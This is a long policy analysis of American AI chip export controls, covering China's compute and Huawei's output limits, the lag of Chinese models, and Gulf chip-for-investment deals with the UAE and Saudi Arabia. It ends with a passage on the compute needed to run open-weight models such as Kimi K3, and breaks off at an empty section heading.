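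Smuggling makes any estimate of China's total compute uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. That would be roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. If the estimate of the non-smuggled compute is right, Epoch AI's low and high estimates for smuggling imply totals of about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. These figures count only chips that physically entered China, so they leave out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

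The gap between China and America is even wider for individual sites than for national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* derives the Chinese figure from satellite images, company disclosures and the site's cooling equipment.

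### Why Huawei can't make more accelerators

Huawei is China's leading designer of accelerators, so its output is a good guide to how far Chinese chips could replace American ones. Epoch AI compares it with Nvidia's:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Accelerators, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

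Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's computing power for 2026 is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the error range. It worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The resulting chip count agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million accelerators. The comparison with Nvidia uses theoretical speeds, and the real gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is less mature.

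Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for its processors. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it uses older machines that need several passes to print the finest patterns. This is slower and makes errors more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

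SMIC also has to throw away many of the processors it makes. The yield is the share that work, and if defects fall at random, it shrinks exponentially as the processor gets larger. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the yield on Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. Huawei's main chip that year, the Ascend 910C, had two processors of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. With the same density of defects, the expected yield for the smaller processor is:

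0.40^(400 ÷ 665) ≈ 0.58

About 58 per cent of the chips would work, though the 950 uses a newer process that may have more defects. Huawei gets the better yield by accepting less room for circuits on each chip.

SMIC could probably make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, calculated that making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, and it put SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000. Huawei's phones and other chip designers also need some of that capacity. Cambricon, one of those designers, wants to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

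High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Before the American controls on it took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks from abroad, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that about 750,000 of that year's Ascends will use a slower kind of memory, 430,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 will use newly smuggled memory, and only 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

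The slower memory is good enough for the first stage of inference, when a chip reads the user's whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. Huawei has designed one version of the Ascend 950 for that stage and keeps its scarce fast memory for another version that can generate the answer quickly.

Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming the source. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes Huawei telling some customers to find the memory for their accelerators themselves, and smugglers bringing it in through Hong Kong using decoy processors. Huawei also plans to present a memory design with data connections twice as dense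 as those in the chips Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026), but the design won't ease the shortage until a factory can make it in volume.

Memory should become less of a problem as CXMT, China's largest memory maker, expands. By then Huawei's weaker processors will matter more. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's advantage in computing power would be:

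2026: 73 times as much usable memory × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable memory × 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

On these figures, Huawei would still produce only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2028, and about 3 per cent of its memory bandwidth. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

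### How developers use the chips they have

In July 2026, a leaked transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and its investors appeared online, giving an unusually detailed account of the company's chip supply. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), Liang said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated Liang, which suggests that the transcript is genuine.

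Cunningham finds Liang's ratio of four to one reasonable for inference. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does as much as eight to ten Huawei Ascends, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication among thousands of chips. A developer with both kinds of chip therefore gets more out of them by using the Ascends to serve customers. Suppose it has 10,000 GB300s and 40,000 Ascends. If it trains on the GB300s and serves customers with the Ascends, it gets the equivalent of 10,000 GB300s for each task. If it does the reverse, it can serve the same number of customers, but its training capacity falls to the equivalent of about 4,400 GB300s.

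Chinese developers seem to divide their work between Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's customers and handle much of the later training that refines a model, but that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

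Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has had more success. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters divided into many groups, known as experts, and uses only about 48 billion parameters for each token. With 35 trillion tokens of training text, the usual formula gives:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

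If Meituan's LongCat model had used all its parameters for every token, training would have taken about 33 times as much computation. Cunningham estimates that the actual training run took around 33 days. He finds Meituan's account technically plausible, but LongCat scores close to Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in outside tests, well below the frontier.

Developers also save compute in other ways. DeepSeek trains with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. LongCat processes only part of a long text at each step and learns to predict several tokens at once. Meituan also grouped its machines so that those that communicate most have the fastest connections, which it says sped up training by about 30 per cent.

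Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the faster Ascend 950s could complete the main training run for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for as many GB300s. His range is 33 to 146 days, because nobody knows how often such a large group of Ascends would fail. The main run may be only a fifth or less of the compute a project needs once experiments are included. He thinks the whole project would take 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year. That is a sixth to a third of the chips of this type in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so China could probably support one or two such projects if it gave them priority.

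Most developers still want foreign compute. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly to the November rule on rented chips. That rule had been in force for only a week, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to get licences. So it could have caused a delay only if suppliers acted early or developers held back in anticipation.

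Companies may also exaggerate their shortages to persuade Beijing to approve more imports. Huawei has the opposite incentive, and one of its executives said in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia for R2 is better evidence than either side's claims, because a company would be unlikely to give up months of work to make a political point.

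### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure China's lag in AI by how long ago an American model first did as well as the best Chinese model does now. The result depends on the tests they choose.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. It estimates both each model's capability and each test's difficulty, so good results on harder tests raise a model's score more. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of selected tests, mostly short programming jobs and tasks that a model carries out as an agent.

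In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) applied both indexes to Kimi K3 just after its July announcement. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 with its own set of nine tests.

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, since 2023 | The best at each point | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
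| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch index, July 2026, preliminary score | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The Epoch index is the better guide to general ability, because Kimi K3 is much stronger in some fields than in others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 cases, while the most capable American models did so in about 20.

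Chinese state media prefer to measure the gap in performance rather than time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because when leading models already get most questions right, a few percentage points can represent the hardest tasks, which may take another six months to master.

The lag is also shortest on the day a new model comes out. If Moonshot releases a model every six months and each one arrives five months behind, the lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. With a year between releases, it grows to 17 months and averages 11. Releases by other Chinese developers in the meantime would shorten the lag somewhat. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says the lag may reach nine months, which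 would still be within the range since 2023.

### Why Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips

Some of the shortage is Beijing's own choice. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told China's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. In 2026 Beijing allowed some H200 imports, but kept the numbers small.

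Chip sales to China can be a misleading measure of Chinese demand, because either government may be blocking them. Geopolitechs notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, but the American government was blocking the sales for most of that time. Companies do buy when both governments let them. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026. At $40,000 each, that is about 60,000 H200s, or roughly 25 per cent of the computing power Huawei produces in an average quarter of 2026. The shipments were only about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, going by the figures in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026).

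A government can have good reasons to refuse chips that its companies want. Chinese officials say they worry about hidden functions in American hardware. China also can't rely on the supply. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, told Global Times of the chip controls that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses".

Beijing also limits chip imports because each developer gains by buying the best chip available, even if China would be better off with a strong supplier of its own. Adapting software to Huawei's chips takes months and exposes faults that Huawei can then fix for everyone. The first company to do this work bears most of the burden, while its competitors share the benefit. If all of them wait for someone else to start, Huawei's software stays poor. Limiting imports makes the large companies do the work at the same time.

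China may also be refusing chips as a bargaining tactic. If American officials believe that China can manage without Nvidia, they may see less point in the controls and relax them. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME about efforts to make Washington think that China "doesn't need U.S. chips".

Under Beijing's policy, a developer that can't get an Nvidia H200 may have to wait for an Ascend chip, which Huawei can't make without more memory. The case-by-case approvals reduce the harm if the Nvidia chips go to the largest training runs. Tao and Chi quote the industry analyst Xiang Ligang as saying that many inference tasks "don't need high-end chips at all".

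### Whether the controls caused the lag

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The United States was already ahead when the controls began. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules of October 2022, too soon for the rules to have made any difference.

The controls have also taken effect slowly. Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's H800 for most of 2023 and have since used smuggled and rented chips. Huawei built its 2025 accelerators largely with processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. It was 2026 before the stockpile of foreign memory began to run out and the United States began to restrict large chip rentals. The steady lag since 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what strict controls would do.

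A rough calculation suggests that the lag depends on much besides chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sevenfold growth takes about 26 months. If the quality of a country's best model depended only on its total compute, China would be about two years behind, around three times the actual average lag. The calculation ignores how each country divides its chips among companies, but the difference between the two lags is large enough to need an explanation.

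One explanation is that developers who are behind can skip many failed experiments because they know which methods worked elsewhere. Chinese developers also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other model's abilities. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and company disclosures. The review found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, partly to make up for the lack of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to stop this. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to know whether the chip controls or the companies' efforts to stop distillation caused it.

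More efficient training helps China less than it may appear. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a method that halves the compute a model needs, an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too, and keeps its tenfold advantage in compute. Chinese companies keep most of the benefit only if the method solves a problem that American companies don't have, such as connecting thousands of weak chips.

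Chinese developers may also lag because they lack money. Their revenue is about a tenth that of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could not have matched American spending even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. However, the controls may have reduced that revenue, because a company short of chips can't serve as many customers.

The evidence that the controls limit China's supply of compute is much stronger than the evidence about their effect on its models. SMIC's difficulties follow directly from the lithography machines it can't buy. Huawei has split its newest accelerator into two versions because it lacks a kind of memory that the United States restricted in December 2024. Both shortages involve products that the controls restrict, which would be unlikely if lack of money or skill were the main cause.

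### Protecting a lead or building an industry

Supporters of the controls argue that the shortage will matter more as AI needs more compute. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei are consistent with that estimate. A lead of several months could also become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, because the leading country could use its better models to improve the next ones. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, which isn't reflected in how many months its models lag behind.

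Opponents of the controls can point to signs that a protected market is already helping Chinese chipmakers. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance has agreed to buy $7 billion worth of its products, according to Cunningham. Huawei moved CANN, its rival to Nvidia's CUDA software, to open-source development in September. As more developers use it, they find more of its faults, and Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

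China wanted its own chip industry before the controls. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls probably sped up this existing policy by giving private companies such as ByteDance a reason to support it. A worldwide memory shortage has also helped CXMT.

The opponents' argument is also much stronger against restrictions on finished accelerators than against restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment. Selling H200s could take customers from Huawei, but selling SMIC better machines would help Huawei directly. As long as Huawei is short of chips to sell, a ban on H200s mainly affects investment, because a memory maker will build more factories if it expects the ban to last.

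Both sides could turn out to be right at different times. The controls might widen the American lead until 2028 and leave China with a much stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Several developments would help to tell which effect is larger:

| What to watch | The controls protect a lead if … | They mainly build an industry if … |
|---|---|---|
| The lag in late 2027, after the memory stockpile has run out | It is well above the average of seven months | It is still about seven months |
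| Huawei's output in 2028 | It is near 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power | It is well above the 6 per cent possible in 2026 |
| Training of the best Chinese models | Developers still keep Nvidia chips for the main run | A leading model comes entirely from Chinese chips |
| The price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China | Buyers still pay far more than the normal price | The extra cost shrinks although the controls remain strict |

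The lag is the least reliable of these signs, because American companies are also restricting distillation, which could slow Chinese developers too. Comparing Chinese developers would help separate the two causes. If the chip controls are the main cause, companies that rent most of their compute abroad, as Moonshot appears to, should slow down more than those with large numbers of Chinese chips, such as Meituan. If distillation matters more, the slowdown should depend on how much each company used American models.

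The price of smuggled chips is harder to observe but more informative, because it reflects how much better buyers think Nvidia's chips are. If developers are still willing to pay a smuggler's premium and risk prosecution for an H200, Huawei has not yet made an adequate substitute.

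## Chips offered to partners in return for investment and safeguards

The United States also uses its control over chips to bargain with friendly countries. In return for an export licence, it can ask a buyer for money, security measures or a promise to avoid a rival's technology. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made the largest such bargain. Since July 2026, its government and main AI company have been able to import American AI chips without individual licences.

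### The agreement with the UAE

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the Abu Dhabi company G42. American officials worried about G42's ties to China and about chips reaching China through the Middle East. According to ThePrint, exporters needed licences to ship advanced chips to parts of the region from October 2023. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced it would invest $1.5 billion in the company.

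In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE signed a framework that Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* calls the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. G42 would build a 5-gigawatt data centre campus, with more than twice OpenAI's total capacity in 2025, and American companies would run most of it. The UAE would strengthen its safeguards against diversion and fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

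Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The table compares this with what American officials later approved. It counts one GB300, the Nvidia chip in most of these deals, as 2.5 H100s, and assumes each chip needs about two kilowatts of data centre capacity.

| UAE project | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported plan, May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year | 1.25 million a year | Promised |
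| Stargate UAE, first 200 megawatts | About 100,000 | 250,000 | Planned for 2026 |
| G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 88,000 | Approved |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Equal to 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip | 19,000 | Approved |
| Microsoft, earlier licences | Equal to 21,500 A100s | 6,800 | In the country by November 2025 |

The two approvals of late 2025 total about 107,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of one year's supply under the plan. Only the last row counts chips that a company has said it already had in the country. Under the full plan, the UAE would receive in 19 months as much compute as Epoch AI's middle estimate for all of China, though American companies would own four-fifths of the compute sent to the UAE.

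The size of the promised investment is also uncertain. In March 2025 the UAE said it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That is $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output, so it would have to draw heavily on its sovereign wealth funds. Matching the five-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus alone would cost about $175 billion to $300 billion, based on estimates of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt of AI data centre, chips included. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* describes the largest pool of Emirati money raised for AI so far, which would pay for about one gigawatt.

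The UAE's money would be an investment rather than a fee, because the UAE would own a share of the American data centres and earn a return on them. The United States already attracts most of the world's private investment in AI, so the promise is worth most to Washington if the money funds data centres that nobody else would have built.

### The decision of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring individual licences for AI chips bound for the UAE if every recipient is on a list of approved buyers, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Other shipments still need a licence. The list includes the UAE's government agencies and armed forces, but not its state-owned companies. It also includes G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Others can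 apply to join, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide.

BIS expects the change to save only about 50 licence applications a year. The UAE still benefits, because each application can cover thousands of chips and take months. The rule does not cap the number of chips, so the limits are now Nvidia's supply and Abu Dhabi's electricity.

G42 and Core42 have this access only until 6 April 2027, while the eight American companies' access has no expiry date. To keep it, G42 and Core42 must become American companies or apply again. The rule does not define what becoming American involves. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that G42 plans to have mainly American owners, and Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) adds that it is considering selling shares to American investors.

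The deadline gives Washington leverage over G42, but it also encourages the company to import as much as it can before April. If G42 becomes American, its managers will be easier to prosecute for breaking export rules, but Washington could no longer use the expiry date to get further concessions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise of matching investment, without giving an amount or a date. It justified the decision mainly on military grounds, citing the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post reports that Emirati officials approached the White House about chips after the campaign began. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connects the decision with the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The UAE therefore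 seems to have secured the decision partly through help in the war, which was not a term of the 2025 bargain.

Critics suspect that private interests mattered too. BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement might be an illegal "pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest. The timing of the Binance deal does not prove that it influenced the rule, but because the policy has so many possible motives, other countries will find it hard to know what they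 would have to do to get the same treatment.

### Saudi Arabia and the Philippines

Saudi Arabia has made a similar bargain on less generous terms. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, received permission in November 2025 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, the same number as G42. That month the kingdom raised its pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and the two governments signed an AI partnership. Humain's chief executive has said that the company won't buy Huawei equipment.

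Saudi buyers still needed licences after the July rule. Saudi Arabia had promised about as much money as the UAE and had also promised to keep the same distance from Huawei, so their different treatment supports the view that the UAE's military help was decisive.

The Philippines has less money to offer, but it has minerals and land. In April 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* describes plans for the group's first infrastructure project, a 16.2-square-kilometre economic security zone north of Manila. BIS doesn't enforce its general chip licence requirement in the Philippines, so the United States can't offer an exemption from chip licences. It has to offer investment and customers instead, which other countries can offer too.

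### Complete AI systems and Pax Silica

The American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order Trump signed in July 2025, makes the exchange of chips for investment and safeguards available to many more countries. Groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications, and American diplomats offer them to foreign governments. Chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority for federal financing.

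The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that they had too few staff for the work. On 16 November, the department named the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one led by the software company Salesforce, whose package runs on American cloud infrastructure and so gives the United States a stronger hold than chip sales do.

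In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the programme could approve "deals industry would pursue anyway". A subsidy for such a deal gets the United States nothing in return. The risk has probably grown since 30 November, when companies became able to apply for help with single deals without offering a full package. The programme would be more useful for foreign policy if officials reserved financing for countries that might otherwise choose a Chinese system.

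Pax Silica concerns the supply chain behind these exports, from minerals and energy to chip factories. According to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), it began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union joined in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that members commit to reducing excessive dependence on others, including China.

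Ten of the governments, including those of the UAE, Qatar, India and Japan, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds its funding unclear. The State Department says it intends to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund, but public records don't show how much Congress has approved or the department has spent. The $250 million would buy about 6,000 accelerators at $40,000 each. A separate project to verify cargo in Panama could receive up to $50 million, but the public listing gave its total funding as zero.

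Membership also offers little protection from American controls. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco declaration. The next day BIS released the rule that put Singapore among the five countries where most buyers need a licence for advanced chips.

### Gulf stakes in American AI companies

Gulf funds also own parts of the companies that use the chips. MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024 and became one of the first shareholders in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, in which Qatar's sovereign wealth fund is also an investor. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI the same month.

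These stakes carry few votes. xAI was valued at $250 billion when it merged with SpaceX, and at that valuation Humain's $3 billion bought about 1.2 per cent of the company. CFIUS could also review any deal that gave a Gulf fund more influence.

The influence is more likely to come from the next round of funding, because a developer that spends more than it earns may hesitate to offend an investor who might invest again. Dario Amodei warned Anthropic's staff of this "soft power" in a memo that WIRED published in July 2025, but argued that the company should still seek Gulf money because its competitors had so much capital. He had previously argued against letting authoritarian governments host large AI data centres, so the company's need for money had already made that position harder to maintain.

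A large investment abroad also puts the investor at risk. If relations broke down, the American government could freeze Emirati shares in OpenAI or an Emirati-owned data centre in Texas, as it has frozen other governments' assets.

### What the supplier can still withhold

Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi, the United States can refuse spare parts, new software and further shipments. Spare parts give it the least power. Meta's 2024 paper "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. If half of those faults were permanent, an operator without replacements would still have about 87 per cent of its chips after three years:

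(1 − 0.045)³ ≈ 0.87

Software matters somewhat more. An operator can keep using the version it has, but new models often need newer versions to run well.

Losing access to future chips would hurt a host country most. If the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, then after two years a country that can't buy new chips would have about a sixth of its former share. The threat of a cutoff gives leverage only while the host wants to stay near the frontier. A government that just needs to run existing models could keep using its old chips for much longer.

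The host country gains power too. In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the "obsolescing bargain". A foreign company has the advantage before it builds a mine or an oil field, because the host needs its money and skill. Afterwards the company can't take the investment home, so the host can demand better terms. Saudi Arabia, for example, had bought out the American owners of the oil company Aramco by 1980. A data centre gives the host similar leverage because its owner depends on local land, power and permits. But unlike an oil field, a data centre relies on equipment that soon becomes outdated, so the host has to keep returning to the supplier.

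### Diversion and compute abroad

The United States could probably have asked for more in the Gulf deals. Supporters of the deals argue that refusing chips would send the buyers to Huawei, but that threat was weak in 2026. Liang Wenfeng equates one Nvidia Blackwell with four Huawei accelerators. By that ratio, replacing 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would take about 2 million from Huawei, more than Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Replacing only the fifth meant for G42 would take over a quarter of Huawei's output, at a time when Chinese developers can't get enough chips. The UAE will have better alternatives if Huawei's output grows.

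Smuggling from a large, well-known campus is a smaller danger than it may appear. David Sacks argued in 2025 that the server racks weigh about two tons and that inspectors could count them. His argument holds for sites that inspectors can enter, but it doesn't cover remote use. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that G42 could rent its computing power to China. The July approval does not override American rules about who may use the chips, and the November rule on large rentals to Chinese companies applies in the UAE too. American officials still have to find out who G42's customers are, and G42 has more to lose than most operators if it deceives them before April 2027.

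Other critics worry about security inside the data centers, where an intruder might copy the weights of a closed model. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the UAE's help against Iran did not show it could "keep a data center secure". Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the new export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). It may do so if American companies run most of the campus to their own standards, but the rule sets no new security standard for G42.

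The campus also lies within range of Iranian weapons. Amazon reported in March 2026 that drones had struck two of its data centres in the UAE. Cloud companies can move customers' work to other regions if they have spare capacity, but they couldn't easily replace a site of several gigawatts. The matching investment would reduce this danger by putting at least as much capacity in the United States, provided that the UAE pays for both on the same schedule.

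## What an open-weight model gives away and what it leaves scarce

A government that can't offer Washington what the UAE offered can still download a capable Chinese model. But it needs chips to run the model, and building a better one would require most of what the original developer had.

### What the download contains

Kimi K3 is one of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot also published a technical report and some of its software, including tools for running AI agents at scale and a library for communication between chips, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

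Moonshot kept Kimi K3's training data private. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that the company explained only how it collected the data, so outsiders can't repeat the training from scratch.

Technical reports are similarly uneven. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) runs to more than 50 pages. About nine cover the model's design, but less than one covers how DeepSeek built the training data, which came to 33 trillion tokens for the larger version. About a page covers ways to prevent unstable training, the problem that takes up much of Meta's OPT logbook. DeepSeek also explains that it first trained specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to imitate them. Like most such papers, the report leaves out most of the failed experiments.

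Open weights may also come with legal conditions. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* notes that K3 has a custom licence instead of a standard one such as MIT, which allows almost any use. A company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

### From one copy to a million users

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, the weights take up 2 terabytes:

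2,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 14.2, so 15 chips

At 4 bits per parameter, they take up half as much:

1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1, so 8 chips

A standard server holds eight accelerators, so the 4-bit version just fits on one server. Storing weights less precisely can make a model worse, but Moonshot and DeepSeek now train their models to work with 4-bit weights.

The server would have 128 gigabytes left for the conversations in progress. If a long conversation takes up 5 gigabytes, the server could handle about 25 at once. Better model design can reduce the memory each conversation needs. DeepSeek reports that for a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only a tenth as much as its predecessor.

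The weights of Moonshot AI's K3 would fit on roughly a dozen H200s, but the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends at least 64 accelerators to run the model efficiently. At $40,000 each, 64 would cost about $2.6 million.

A popular service needs far more chips. Suppose the 2-trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 100 billion operations. An H200 that achieved a fifth of its top 8-bit speed could process about 4,000 tokens per second. If a million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, the service would need about 290 of these chips, and more at busy times. If they each used a million tokens a day because they were running programming agents, the service would need about 2,900.

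Running a new model can also take skills that few people have. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how engineers adapted SGLang, a free program for running models, to K3's unusual design. They worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to have it ready on the day Moonshot released the weights. Once specialists have adapted the program, everyone else can use it. SemiAnalysis reports that the teams behind SGLang and a similar program have founded companies that each raised hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that investors value the skill highly.

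### Free training but costly inference

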